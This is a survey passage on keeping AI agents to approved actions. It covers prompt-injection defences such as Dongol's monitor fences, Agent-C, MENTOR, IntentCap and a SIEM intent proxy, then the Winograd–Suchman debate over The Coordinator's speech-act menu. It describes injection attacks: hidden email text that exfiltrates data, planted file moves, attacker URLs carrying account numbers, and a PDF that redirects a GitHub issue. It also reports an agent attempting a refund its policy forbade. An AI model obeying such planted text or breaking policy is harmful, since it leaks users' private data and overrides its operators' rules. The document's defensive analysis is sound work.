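If a user asks an assistant to reply to an email from an attacker, the plan itself sends the attacker a message. Hidden text in the email could make the assistant look up extra confidential information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. Actions that look harmless can also cause harm in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant whose plan uses only `find` and `mv`, the commands for finding and moving files. Planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

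Like any typed call, an approved action is only as safe as its least restricted argument. To address this weakness, type-directed privilege separation limits arguments to safe data types, and CaMeL tracks the data that goes into them.

Dongol considers a model that may issue calls that aren't in the plan. A monitor outside the model allows or denies each call. In one example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent has her account number and can fetch web pages. The email contains an instruction to fetch an address on the attacker's website with the account number at the end, so the request itself would send the attacker the number. The remedy is a fence, a rule that has the monitor withdraw the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email.

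Dongol defines security by comparing the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if, for any two possible values of the user's private data that an attacker can tell apart from what the agent sends, the attacker could also tell them apart from what the reference agent sends. If Alice's plan was to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, sending it passes this test even when a planted instruction triggers it, but adding a password reset code to the reply fails.

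Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that a fence makes every plan secure in this sense, under certain conditions. No later than the first untrusted read, the monitor must permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could call. Each injection may cause only one call, and the moments at which the model follows injections can't depend on the secrets. The theorem covers leaks but not other unwanted actions, such as cancelling an appointment. An agent that has to read an email and then answer it also can't do its job if the fence removes its ability to send. A monitor that denies every call would pass the security test, so a designer has to check separately whether the agent still gets anything done.

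### Where a closed list is acceptable

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and they conclude that general-purpose agents cannot yet be secured. They then consider which designs suit each of ten applications.

The action-selector pattern can be used for two of the ten, but it fits only the first well. This is a furniture shop's chatbot that can file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. Customers can already do these things on the shop's website, so the list of actions in effect already exists. The second is an assistant that finds and organises files. The pattern makes it immune to planted text, but someone has to do most of the work by writing the commands, and the user loses most of the benefit of a model that can interpret a vague search. A request such as "Go through my Downloads folder and order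 all files into categories" is hard to reduce to a prewritten command.

Plan-then-execute suits the file assistant, a database assistant, and an email and calendar assistant. The email and calendar assistant loses little capability, since the right sequence of actions rarely depends on what a stranger has written. Even so, "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week" needs a plan that allows for an unknown number of recipients. The database assistant loses more, because it can no longer look at the results of a query and decide that it needs another one.

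Neither pattern is among the designs recommended for a programming assistant. In the safest option, a second model converts outside documentation into a rigid description of its functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most, so the assistant never sees the explanations and examples that a human programmer would read first. For a medical chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a summary of symptoms with no free-text answers. They expect it to remain useful if symptoms fit a rigid format, which is a big assumption for a patient whose complaint is that something feels wrong.

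A closed list therefore seems acceptable when the designer can foresee nearly all reasonable requests and one step rarely depends on the result of another. However, the ten cases are analyses on paper and don't measure how many real requests each design would reject.

### Six intents for a security team

Computer security teams have a good reason to want a list of approved actions. They read logs of activity on their company's machines, and attackers write part of those logs. For example, an attacker can try to log in with an instruction to an AI as the username. If the model that reads the log can also run commands, the attacker may be able to run them too.

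In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built, in which a model analyses an alert and proposes one or more of six intents: block an IP address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account, or run a custom script. The model supplies an argument with each intent, such as the address to block, but never writes a command. A central program called the manager fills in a template to produce the command for Linux, Windows or macOS.

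Every command must pass three checks before it leaves the manager. The intent must be on the list. The argument must match its schema, so `198.51.100.7` passes as an address but the same address followed by a second command doesn't. Finally, the system scans the finished command to confirm it uses only permitted programs and contains no characters with special meaning on the command line. This last check matters most for arguments such as file names, which can contain almost anything.

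The sixth intent, "custom script", suggests that five specific actions weren't enough. The manager supplies the script's template, so the model still can't write its own. But the intent's name doesn't specify what the script does, so anyone who wants to know its worst possible effect has to read every template, and reread them whenever an operator adds one.

Koutidis and colleagues tested the list on 54 simulated alerts from three kinds of attack, and the model proposed 41 actions. For repeated attempts to guess a password, it made 36 proposals to block an address, all with the right action and target, even on an alert with a planted instruction. It did worse on the other two attacks, which produced 28 alerts but only five proposals, none of them fully right. In one, the model correctly chose to kill a process but took the target from the wrong part of the alert. In the other four, an intruder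 was using a stolen account. The model proposed blocking the intruder's address, but it should have proposed disabling the account, because an intruder with a working password can connect from another address.

The system held all 41 proposals for human approval and carried out none, so the test is better evidence about the model's choices than about the checks. According to Koutidis and colleagues, the argument check would have stopped the misdirected kill command. Nothing would have stopped the four wrong blocks, which were well-formed calls to a permitted action. The researchers count these blocks as contained because the action was on the safe list. That is fair as a claim about damage, but the stolen account would still have been open. A block on the company's own mail server would also pass the format checks.

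The paper's most prominent figure, 94.5%, is the detection rate of a separate filter that uses extra LLM calls to look for planted instructions. The filter caught 189 of 200 hostile inputs, against 50 for the unprotected model, and wrongly stopped one of 1,000 harmless log lines. It also raised the typical response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The list of intents is meant to handle inputs like the 11 that the filter missed.

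### Rules about the order of calls

A check on one call at a time can miss a harmful sequence. Looking up an order is a normal thing for a shop's agent to do, but not before it knows who is asking. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* with a system called Agent-C, in which a developer writes rules about sequences of typed calls. Leaving out a few details, the rule for looking up orders is:

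∀t [ call_t = `get_order_details`(o) ⇒ ∃t′ < t ( call_t′ = `find_user_id_by_email` ∧ output_t′ = owner(o) ) ]

The rule requires the agent to look up a user by email before it asks for the details of order o, and that user must own o. Other rules can require a call to happen later. For example, an agent that opens a file must eventually close it.

Agent-C keeps a record of all calls so far and their results. When the model proposes a call, the system adds it to the record and passes the record and the rules to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If they can, some acceptable way of continuing exists and the call goes ahead. For example, if the rules require every opened file to be closed, an agent may open a file because it can still close it later, but it can't finish normally while the file is open. If the record and the rules can't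 all be true together, the system discards the call and has the model generate another. After a set number of failures, it records an error in place of a call.

Agent-C lets through only calls that the solver has accepted, which guarantees that if the record satisfied the rules before a call, it still satisfies them afterwards. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the rules themselves. The shop's policy also allows customers to identify themselves by name and postcode, so a developer who wrote only the email rule would lock out honest customers who gave those details instead.

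In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions but still tried to send the money to PayPal. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

Kamath and colleagues ran the system on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 retail and 17 airline scenarios in which the user tries to get the agent to break the rules. The models date from 2025.

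| Model and setting | Tasks completed within the rules, without and with Agent-C | Harmful goals achieved, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5%, 53.3% | 13.7%, 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3%, 35.8% | 5.9%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5%, 80.5% | 29.4%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0%, 43.5% | 11.8%, 0% |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0%, 73.6% | 3.9%, 0% |
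| GPT-5, airline | 38.0%, 42.8% | 2.0%, 0% |

The zeros are impressive but not surprising, since the system blocks exactly what the rules forbid. With 17 scenarios per setting, Claude's 29.4% is five successes. The gain in the middle column is more interesting, because one might expect restrictions to reduce the number of completed tasks. Part of it arises because Kamath and colleagues count a task as a failure if an unrestricted agent completed it by breaking a rule, which makes their measure stricter than utility in the usual sense. The rules also slowed the agent down, with Qwen3-32B taking 480 seconds per ordinary task instead of 333.

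Blocking a bad call doesn't show the agent what a good one would be. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found in *MENTOR* that agents under other guards often kept proposing the same forbidden call. Their system uses a company's manual to work out which calls would bring the task closer to completion. If the travel policy requires checking the distance before booking a train and an agent tries to book first, MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check.

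Anand and colleagues scored agents by the share of tasks completed correctly in all five runs. On a set of retail tasks, the open model Gemma 4 scored 16% without a guard, between 19% and 21% with three guards that mainly block (Agent-C was not among them), and 40% with MENTOR. MENTOR helped Claude Haiku 4.5 less, raising its score on the same tasks from 23% to 26%. MENTOR also relies on an LLM to translate the manual into formal rules. They don't claim that the translation is always correct, and the system will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one.

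### When a request is not on the list

Defenders of a short list accept that an agent will refuse some reasonable requests. The furniture chatbot compares each message with a list of requests its developers foresaw, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that it will block a harmless message that is too unlike the requests on the list. The security system can contain an attack but can't repair the damage. Koutidis and colleagues say it needs a longer list or a person's approval to apply patches or restore earlier settings. Some systems write new permissions for each task, but a system with a fixed list must either refuse an unlisted request or ask someone.

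The shop wanted its agent to refuse the refund to PayPal. Other requests are missing from the list only because nobody thought of them. Software that checks a list can't distinguish these two cases but a person can, which is why so many of these designs include a person as a fallback.

People are not a perfect safeguard either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions and that annoyed ones stop reading. The scope of an approval also matters. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, and the monitor then permits the agent's next `send` call, whatever it contains. A planted instruction makes the agent send her private data to the attacker first. This uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply Alice wanted.

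## The objection that intentions do not come in preset categories

Some critics argue that people often have no definite intention when they begin to speak, and that they work out what they want with whoever they are talking to. A designer who finds a request missing from a list can add it or pass it to a person. But if the critics are right, a longer list won't help much, because at first there is often no definite intention to match against its entries.

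The best-documented case is The Coordinator, an office message system of the 1980s whose users labelled their own messages with speech acts from a short menu. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist who had developed the ideas behind it with Fernando Flores, argued about it in print with Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

### How The Coordinator worked

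Action Technologies sold The Coordinator for IBM-compatible PCs, and companies used it in sales, finance, planning and general management. In *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction* (1988), Flores, Graves and colleagues argued that ordinary electronic mail delivered more and more messages without helping people work out which ones required them to do something. Their own colleagues kept apologising for being two weeks behind with their mail. In their view, an organisation works through requests and promises, so a message system should keep track of those.

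A user of The Coordinator therefore started a conversation by choosing from a menu. "Request" and "Offer" opened a "conversation for action", while "Declare an opening" opened a "conversation for possibilities", in which nobody had to promise anything. After choosing "Request", the user named the recipient, gave a short heading and could type anything under the prompt "What is your request?" The program then asked for three optional dates, one for a reply, one for completion and one for an alert.

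The software did not interpret the text. The whole request could be "Noon?", which is enough for two people who often have lunch together. As in KQML, the label came from a fixed list and the content was unrestricted, but here people chose the labels and other people read them.

The recipient also chose from a menu. The standard answers were "Promise", "Counter-offer" and "Decline", and "Report-completion" was for someone who had already done the job. Four other options left the state of the conversation unchanged. "Acknowledge" confirmed receipt, "Interim-report" reported progress, "Commit-to-commit" promised a decision by a certain date, and "Free-form" allowed any other comment or question. If the recipient chose "Promise", the program wrote "I promise to do as you request", and users often sent such ready-made replies without adding anything.

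The labels later helped users find out what they had to do. Users could list every conversation in which someone was waiting for them, or every promise they had made. The two lists differ because a person who has received an offer owes an answer but hasn't promised anything. An ordinary mail program couldn't produce either list because it didn't record who owed what to whom.

### One request from start to finish

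In a 1986 book, Winograd and Flores drew the conversation for action as a state diagram. Each numbered circle is a state the conversation can be in, and each arrow is a speech act that moves it to another state. Dix, Finlay and colleagues (1993), in *Computer-Supported Cooperative Work*, a set of textbook slides, illustrate it with Alison, who wants a market survey on chocolate mousse, and Brian, who may have it. These are the main arrows:

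| State | Speech act | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alison requests the survey | 2 |
| 2 | Brian promises it | 3 |
| 2 | Brian makes a counter-offer | 6 |
| 6 | Alison accepts the counter-offer | 3 |
| 6 | Alison makes a counter-offer of her own | 2 |
| 3 | Brian reports that he has delivered | 4 |
| 4 | Alison declares the matter complete | 5 |

States 7, 8 and 9 are endings in which Alison doesn't get what she asked for, because someone has refused, withdrawn or gone back on a promise.

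Suppose Alison needs the survey for a meeting on Thursday. She chooses "Request" and asks for an answer by Tuesday, which leaves her time to find the figures elsewhere if Brian can't help. If Brian had the survey, he could choose "Promise", and the conversation would go straight to state 3. But he has only the summary figures, so he chooses "Counter-offer" and says so. Alison replies that the summary will do. Her acceptance also takes the conversation to state 3, but Brian now owes her the summary instead of the survey.

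Brian's menu no longer includes "Decline". He can send an interim report, cancel, cancel and promise something else, or report completion. He sends the figures and chooses "Report-completion". The conversation is still open, because only Alison can declare that she has what she wanted. Dix and colleagues write that in speech she would just say "thanks".

The diagram handles a change in what Alison wants well, but it can't represent doubt about whether she is asking for anything. Flores and colleagues acknowledged that a user of The Coordinator couldn't leave it unclear whether a message was a request, and could hardly "suggest" something just to see whether the other person would take it up. In their example, someone who wants a visitor to leave looks at a watch and stacks the papers on the desk. Saying "I request that you leave" would be a different act with different consequences.

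The "Free-form" option solved only part of this problem. Because the sender could have chosen "Request", a recipient might infer that a free-form message wasn't a request.

Flores and colleagues thought the gain in clarity was worth the loss, at least in suitable offices. They wanted the menu to "coach" its users. Each time users picked a label, they would have to ask themselves what they were trying to do, and in time they would also notice requests and promises away from the computer. Some people called such programs "missionary software". Flores and colleagues answered that users who felt manipulated would probably reject, ignore or subvert the program.

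### Suchman's argument

In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), Suchman objected to the theory of language behind the menu and to the power the menu gave some people over others.

On her account, speech act theory treats language as a tool for expressing an intention to someone else. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of real talk in detail, had found that intentions are less settled than this view implies. Speakers watch how their listeners respond and adjust what they are saying as they speak, so the listener helps shape what the speaker ends up meaning.

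Suppose Alison says to Brian, "That mousse survey must be nearly finished." If he answers "I'll send it over", she has made a request and he has granted it. If he looks alarmed, she may add "No rush, I was just curious", and then she hasn't asked for anything. Before he reacted, Alison might not have been able to say which she intended, but the Coordinator would make her choose between "Request" and something else by then. Suchman cites John Bowers and John Churcher, who concluded that designers who build expected sequences of talk into a system, and ignore how unpredictable talk is, end up "unwittingly coercing their users".

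An outside observer would find remarks like Alison's hard to classify, and The Coordinator avoided that difficulty by making speakers classify their own remarks. Suchman considers two assumptions that could justify this. One is that the intention is already in the message and the label only makes it visible, which the conversation analysts had challenged. The other is that people are careless about their intentions and would benefit from being pressed to be clear. In that case, she says, the machine becomes an instructor and monitor of its users.

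She adds that a simple category can cover complicated things. Everyone understands the word "request", but knowing how to ask a particular colleague for a particular thing takes experience and tact. She compares the designers' plan to training painters with a scheme of primary colours.

Suchman's argument about power starts from a 1966 lecture by the sociologist Harvey Sacks about teenagers and their cars. Adults had categorized these young people as "teenagers" and thought they knew what teenagers were like. Some of them adopted their own category, "hotrodder", and decided who counted as one and how one should behave. This gave them back some control over how others could describe them. Suchman concludes that systems of categories are a means of keeping people in order, and that people who refuse a scheme imposed from outside are resisting control.

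The designers of The Coordinator wrote the scheme, and managers brought it into the office. The software also recorded who had promised what, and people could later use this record to hold each other to account. Suchman compares it to a bookkeeper's ledger of debts paid and outstanding.

She also points to a tension in the designers' own account. They had offered their distinctions as a way to manage work in a less "panicked, confused atmosphere", but they reported that The Coordinator did best where people were already confident of their position and knew what others expected of them. Suchman concludes that it was a tool for reproducing an established order. This is a little hasty, because Flores and colleagues had said that a stable office might be hierarchical or democratic, as long as its members basically agreed about their roles. A tool that depends on agreed roles doesn't have to favour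 the people at the top. However, they also listed being able to refuse a request without fear among the things that made an office suitable, and junior staff are the least likely to be able to do that.

### Winograd's reply

Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, agreed that no system of categories can capture all of social life. He said that he and Flores had asked how to design things that help people act, and had never tried to build a complete system. The programs of the time could work only with explicit categories, so a designer had to choose some, but that choice didn't rule out other descriptions. Rudolf Laban's notation for dance, for example, records movements in a fixed set of symbols, and people can still study a dance in other ways.

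Winograd's main comparison was with bookkeeping, which he took from Suchman's remark about the ledger. His grandfather started a small business early in the twentieth century. He took money out of his pocket when he bought something and put money in when he sold something. This worked well enough with an employee or two, although he became a little more careful about who was putting money in which pocket. As the business grew, he had to know how much money had come in and for what, and the tax authorities wanted more evidence than his memory.

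Winograd thinks commitments follow the same course. People who see each other every day can remember who promised what, and ask if they forget. A company with 10,000 employees around the world and thousands of suppliers can't work that way. If every business invented its own accounting procedures, no two could match their accounts and complete a deal. Shared categories restrict what each person can write, but they allow strangers to cooperate on a scale that would otherwise be impossible. Winograd thinks large organisations have no real choice about whether to have a standard structure, so for him the question is how to impose one appropriately.

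He conceded to Suchman that explicit labels suit some situations much better than others, and that the people who do the work have to take part in designing the categories for it. Action Technologies had since produced a graphical tool meant to help them do so. He also agreed that it is dangerous to believe any set of categories captures everything that matters, just as it is dangerous for a bookkeeper to think the accounts must be right because the spreadsheet adds up.

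Winograd gave evidence for the first concession. The Coordinator and its successors were much more successful at managing engineering change orders, which are formal requests to alter a product's design, in a large manufacturing division than at structuring how researchers interacted in a telecommunications laboratory. As a rule of thumb, he suggested that people value explicit structure when it replaces a jumble of paper forms and inflexible data-processing programs, but see it as an imposition when it replaces ordinary email. Hiring in large organisations was another success, because law and company policy already required records of it. Winograd gave no figures for any of these cases, and he had helped to create the approach. But he had no obvious reason to invent the poor laboratory result, which counts against his own product.

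The bookkeeping comparison supports shared records better than it supports labelling intentions. Two people who count the money in a till should get the same answer, but Alison and Brian can honestly disagree about whether she asked for the survey. Flores and colleagues accepted that a speaker and a hearer may differ about what would fulfil a request. A bookkeeper also usually records a sale after it has happened, so the entry doesn't change the sale. A Coordinator user labelled the message while writing it, and the recipient read the label as part of the message. The difference is one of degree, since bookkeepers also make judgements, such as whether a repair counts as an expense or an investment.

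Winograd's position in 1994 was also more modest than the one Suchman had attacked. In 1988 he and his co-authors called requests and promises "universal with respect to time and culture" and presented the software as revealing how cooperation works. In his reply he claimed only that his theory was one valid theory among others and that people should judge it by its usefulness. He still held that requests, commitments and declarations of completion are implicit wherever people coordinate their actions. Suchman's evidence about conversation is relevant to that belief, but an engineer could reject the belief and still find the menu useful.

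### Suchman's rejoinder

The journal that carried Winograd's reply also printed twelve commentaries, some of which read Suchman as opposing generalisation or categories as such. Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, denied both and accepted that categories can enable people as well as constrain them. She objected to some people imposing categories on others for the others' supposed improvement, and to designers who presented managers' concerns as if everyone shared them.

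She therefore did not accept that "effective coordination" was a neutral goal. People in an organisation have different and sometimes conflicting interests, so there is no single measure of its effectiveness. A list of overdue promises may help Alison plan her week, but it may also make Brian look unreliable when a supplier caused the delay. One commentator had written that people would judge such systems mainly on performance and not on politics. Suchman answered that someone first has to decide what counts as good performance, and that this decision is political. Even if The Coordinator made office work more orderly, she would still ask whose interests the order served.

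This answers part of Winograd's argument but not his point about size. A company with 10,000 employees needs some common way to record commitments, whoever chooses it. If Suchman is right, the employees should have a say in that choice, and Winograd had already conceded something close to this.

Suchman also acknowledged that she based her critique on what the designers had written, not on a study of people using the system. She defended this by arguing that designers' claims about their products are open to criticism like any others. She was undecided about how much the political effects of a set of categories depend on its design and how much they depend on what people do with it. She agreed with another commentator, Orlikowski, that only a study of a particular system in use can establish whom its categories help and whom they restrict.

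### What happened in offices

Reports from offices were mixed. Winograd and Flores had written that The Coordinator was being used to manage large software projects and that people on those projects reported much higher productivity. Suchman, by contrast, cited field research by Bullen and Bennett and an earlier field experiment by Johnson and colleagues as evidence that users took up some parts of the system and ignored others as it suited them.

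*Groupware in practice* (Bullen and Bennett, 1990) examined how several work groups used commercial groupware, or software designed for groups. People often said they valued the electronic mail features most, and many groups found it hard to make other features part of their routine. This is consistent with users wanting to send messages and having little interest in the other features. But most of the products had no menu of speech acts, so the result can't establish that the labels put people off.

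Suchman saw two ways to interpret such selective use. It could be a failure, either of the design or of users who lacked discipline. Or it could mean that The Coordinator succeeded where it did because people could adapt it to their own purposes, not because its theory was right. The "Free-form" option would have made adapting it easier, since a group that disliked the labels could still use the program as ordinary mail.

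Grudin's *Groupware and Social Dynamics* retells a clearer failure described by Carasik and Grantham. Users complained that The Coordinator didn't fit the way they worked, and they kept using it mainly because managers urged them to. One frustrated user threw the software and its manuals out of his office. The group stopped using it after six weeks.

The complaint about fit may not support Suchman, because Grudin describes other reasons why software for groups fails, and they apply even to products with no theory of intention. One is that the people who do the extra work are often not the ones who benefit. An automatic meeting scheduler mostly helps whoever calls the meetings, but it works only if everyone else keeps an electronic calendar, and many people don't bother. The Coordinator prompted every user for labels and dates, and a manager with many requests outstanding probably gained the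 most from them. Flores and colleagues claimed that users didn't experience the labelling as extra work, because it replaced some of their typing. The reduced typing doesn't seem to have won over the users in Carasik and Grantham's case.

Groupware also works only if most of the group uses it. If Brian answers Alison's request by telephone, the program still lists her as waiting. A few colleagues who prefer the telephone can make everyone's lists unreliable, even if the categories match what people mean. A six-week trial that ends badly is therefore weak evidence about whether intentions fit preset categories.

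Grudin's other examples support a more limited version of the objection. Ishii and Ohkubo, who were designing software to support office procedures, started from an office handbook and interviews with clerks. They found so many shortcuts and modifications that they had trouble determining the standard procedure. Their design accounted for this, but the software still ran into difficulty when something unpredicted prevented a procedure from finishing. Descriptions of office work can evidently be incomplete even when nobody is trying to classify an intention.

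### Labels for one's own words

The Coordinator made people label their own messages with labels that other people then read. Some of Suchman's objections depend on this. A person who has to mark a remark as a request may sound stiff, and can no longer just hint and wait to see what happens. These problems don't arise when a clinic's receptionist hears "Thursday's no good for the dentist any more" and files it under "reschedule", because the caller has spoken normally and never sees the heading. The heading also doesn't train the caller to think in the clinic's categories.

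The claim that intentions take shape in conversation applies to the receptionist's list as well, since the caller may not have decided yet whether to move the appointment. A receptionist can ask before choosing a heading, which gives the caller time to decide, while the Coordinator required a label on the first message. The objection is therefore much stronger against a system that fixes the label early than against one that waits until the two people have agreed on what to do. But if the receptionist guesses wrong, the caller may not find out until Thursday, whereas a Coordinator user at least knew which label the message carried.

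Any list also loses detail, whoever applies it, as `reschedule` did with the dentist request. This matters only if someone later needs the detail. The tax authorities didn't need to know the mood of the customers of Winograd's grandfather, but a colleague who has to renegotiate one of Brian's promises may need to know how reluctantly Brian made it.

The change orders count against the broadest form of the objection, since they show that some intentions do come in preset categories when an institution has supplied the categories. An engineer who wants to alter a part at a company with a change-order procedure can intend specifically to submit a change order, because the company has created that kind of request and its staff have learned to make it. The furniture shop's returns and cancellations are similar. Researchers talking over a half-formed idea have no such procedure to follow, and the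 same approach did worse in the laboratory.

Suchman's point about control holds whoever applies the labels. A clinic that lets patients only book, move or cancel has decided what they can ask for, even if its receptionist categorizes every request. How much power this gives the clinic depends on whether patients can get the list changed or go elsewhere. A patient who dislikes the three options can perhaps call another clinic, but an employee whose manager insists on The Coordinator has less choice. It is also harder for the employee to explain away "I promise to do as you request" afterwards than a casual spoken "sure".

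## Combining fixed actions in code, or building a vocabulary for each task

Two groups of designers accept that a short list of intents written in advance won't cover every request. Some companies have a category for change orders, for example, but nobody has created one for moving a dentist appointment around a child's recital. Both groups still want software to check what an agent does. One group keeps a list of basic actions and lets the agent combine them in a program. The other writes a new list for each community of users, or even for each task.

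### The dentist request as a program

A code action is a step in which the agent writes and runs a short program instead of issuing one typed call. For the dentist request, the program might be:

```python
recital = get_event("maya-recital")
moved = False

for slot in free_slots("dentist-thu", "2026-12-14", "2026-12-18"):
    clash = slot.start < recital.end and recital.start < slot.end
    if not clash and reschedule("dentist-thu", slot.start):
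        moved = True
        break

if not moved:
    ask_user("No free slot next week avoids the recital. Keep Thursday?")
```

Four of these commands come from the agent's list, and the rest of the code is ordinary Python. `get_event` and `free_slots` look things up, `reschedule` requests a new time from the clinic and returns whether the clinic accepted, and `ask_user` sends the user a question.

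The variable `recital` stores the time of the recital for later steps. The line that defines `clash` tests whether two periods overlap, which they do if each starts before the other ends. If Maya plays from three to five on Wednesday, the program skips a slot at four, which the typed call alone would have allowed. If a slot is refused because it has been taken, such as Tuesday at ten, the loop tries the next free time.

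An agent with typed calls can reach the same outcome, but the model has to read each call's result before writing the next one. If the clinic turns down three slots and accepts the fourth, the model writes six calls, two to look things up and four to reschedule. It could fail to account for the recital in any of them. With a code action, the model writes one program that applies the same condition every time. Whether agents also finish more tasks this way has to be measured.

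The program also avoids the problem this request caused for the action-selector pattern. Ordinary code reads the calendar, so instructions an attacker hides in an invitation never reach the model. In effect, the agent follows the plan-then-execute pattern, with branches added to the plan. Someone who can edit the calendar could still extend the recital to fill the whole week, so that every slot would conflict with it.

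The apology is still missing, because code can't supply an action that the list lacks. If the designer added an apology action with a free-text field, conditions and loops couldn't check its tone. Unstated preferences are missing too. The program takes the first free slot, even if it is at eight in the morning or starts ten minutes after the recital on the other side of town. The model might include an allowance for travel time in the program, but it might not, and any allowance would be another guess.

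Like the typed call, the program encodes one reading of "unless it clashes". Someone who reads Python can at least see which reading the agent chose, but most dental patients can't.

### What a check on each call misses

The three clinic actions without a note field allowed 8,080 different calls. A program that makes five of these calls in a row has 8,080⁵ possible versions, or more than 10¹⁹, even without conditions or loops. An agent that issues typed calls one at a time can produce the same sequences. But a program can compute the arguments while it runs, so software that checks the program beforehand may not be able to determine what the calls will be.

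As with the file assistant that used only `find` and `mv`, calls that are harmless separately can do harm together:

```python
for event in list_events():
    cancel(event.id)
```

If `cancel` is on the list and every event belongs to the user, each call passes, and the program empties the calendar. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a general rule for a sequence of actions α = (a₁, …, a_k):

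α is permitted if and only if (a₁ ∈ D₁ ∧ … ∧ a_k ∈ D_k) ∧ G(α)

D_j is the set of actions permitted at step j, and G is a condition on the whole sequence, such as a required order or a limit on the total risk. In their example, an institution lets an employee both draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not in the same workflow. Agent-C's rules about the order of calls are one kind of G. A limit on cancellations per day would be another, and would stop the loop above.

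Conditions can leak information even when every call is acceptable. Suppose a program contains these lines:

```python
if get_event("oncology"):
    reschedule("dentist-thu", tuesday_10)
else:
    reschedule("dentist-thu", tuesday_11)
```

Both calls are routine, but anyone who knows the rule and can see the clinic's diary learns whether the patient has a cancer appointment. With 200 open slots, the choice of slot can carry log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, per call. To prevent this, a system has to track which data influenced the choice. CaMeL, for example, tracks data through a program.

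No general procedure can tell, for every program, before it runs, whether it will ever reach a line that calls `cancel`, a result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. Designers can avoid this problem by allowing only loops over lists of known length. Every program then finishes, so a full check is possible in principle, though it may be slow. Designers can also check each call as the program reaches it, but a program that fails a check halfway through may already have cancelled twenty appointments.

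All this assumes that the program can affect things outside itself only through the listed actions. Ordinary Python can open files and network connections, so whatever runs the program has to block that access. Otherwise the agent has the equivalent of OpenAI's `code_exec` tool, regardless of what is on the list.

### A vocabulary for each community

Code lets an agent do more with a fixed list of actions, but it doesn't change what each action means. In the 2011 collection by Chopra and colleagues, Singh argued that the meaning of a message depends on its setting, and so advised giving up on a general-purpose language.

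Singh's example is a price quote. On a stock exchange, a quote reports the last price at which someone traded. In a shop, it is normally a firm offer to sell. In an auction, the last bid is both a fact and a commitment, because anyone who exceeds it takes precedence. An agent that receives a number labelled `inform` can't tell which of these it has. He regarded the usual half-dozen types as idealised patterns, useful as test cases but incomplete for practical purposes.

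He therefore wanted to standardise only the way communities write their vocabularies. His "metastandard" lets a community do three things: add a message type by defining how it changes who owes what to whom, specialise a type for a narrower setting, or generalise one to cover several settings. For example, a group that shares resources might add "sublease a resource" and specialise it for durable goods, so that whoever takes the goods also commits to returning them.

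A group of clinics could do the same with `reschedule`. The basic type would release the clinic from holding the old time and commit it to holding the new one. A special type for changes at less than a week's notice could also commit the patient to a fee. The dentist request would fall under the special type, so the patient's agent should mention the fee before agreeing.

Singh acknowledged that such a standard has conflicting requirements. It breaks up into dialects if anyone can extend it, but if extending it is difficult, people stretch the existing types and may end up using `inform` for every message. Local vocabularies also save less work than the shared one that KQML's designers wanted. An agent that deals with a clinic, an airline and a furniture shop may need three vocabularies. Someone then has to translate between them, although this is easier if all three define their messages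 by commitments.

Singh still held this view in 2025. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) points out that a referee can make something a foul by saying "foul", but a player can't. It also describes tools a community can use to write and test its own protocol. For each message, the designer states what information the sender must already have and what information the message creates. In a simple purchase, the buyer's `Request` creates an order number and names an item. The seller's `Shipment` and the buyer's `Payment` both require the order number and the item. `Shipment` creates a delivery status, and `Payment` creates a record of payment. The buyer can therefore pay before or after delivery without the designer having to list both sequences.

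One of the tools checks that every exchange can finish and that two messages can't set the same value. The researchers gave it a faulty version in which both `Shipment` and `Payment` created the payment record and nothing created the delivery status, and it found both errors. It can't detect when a community has left out a message its members will want to send.

Online commerce also seems to be heading for several vocabularies. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), a trade press article, warns merchants not to wait for a single agent shopping protocol to win, because probably none will. UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol, lets businesses and platforms declare which extensions they support and activates only those that both declare. This is only weak support for Singh, since competing companies would probably produce several protocols even if he were wrong about meaning.

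### IntentCap's permissions for a single task

A community's vocabulary still has to serve many tasks. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents IntentCap, a prototype that writes new permissions for each task and lets them expire.

In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two selected PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue in a named repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An issue is a note about a problem or a piece of work. Hidden text in one PDF tells the agent to create the issue in `attacker/repo` instead. A list of approved actions doesn't prevent this, because creating an issue is approved and the list doesn't distinguish the attacker's repository from any other. The same error can happen without an attacker if the model mistakes a table heading for the repository's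 name.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a system must let each of four sources fill in only its own parts of a permission. The user's request supplies the goal, the selected files, the destinations and any approvals. Workflow instructions, such as a manual for extracting tables, supply the procedure. Tool schemas define the calls the agent can make. The runtime environment, which includes file contents and tool results, supplies observed values.

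IntentCap first labels each input by its position. A message from the user counts as user intent, and a tool's response always counts as runtime environment. Text of unclear origin, such as a document the user has pasted in, can't grant any authority. IntentCap then extracts the most that the user has authorised from structured parts of the message, here the two files and the repository `org/proj`.

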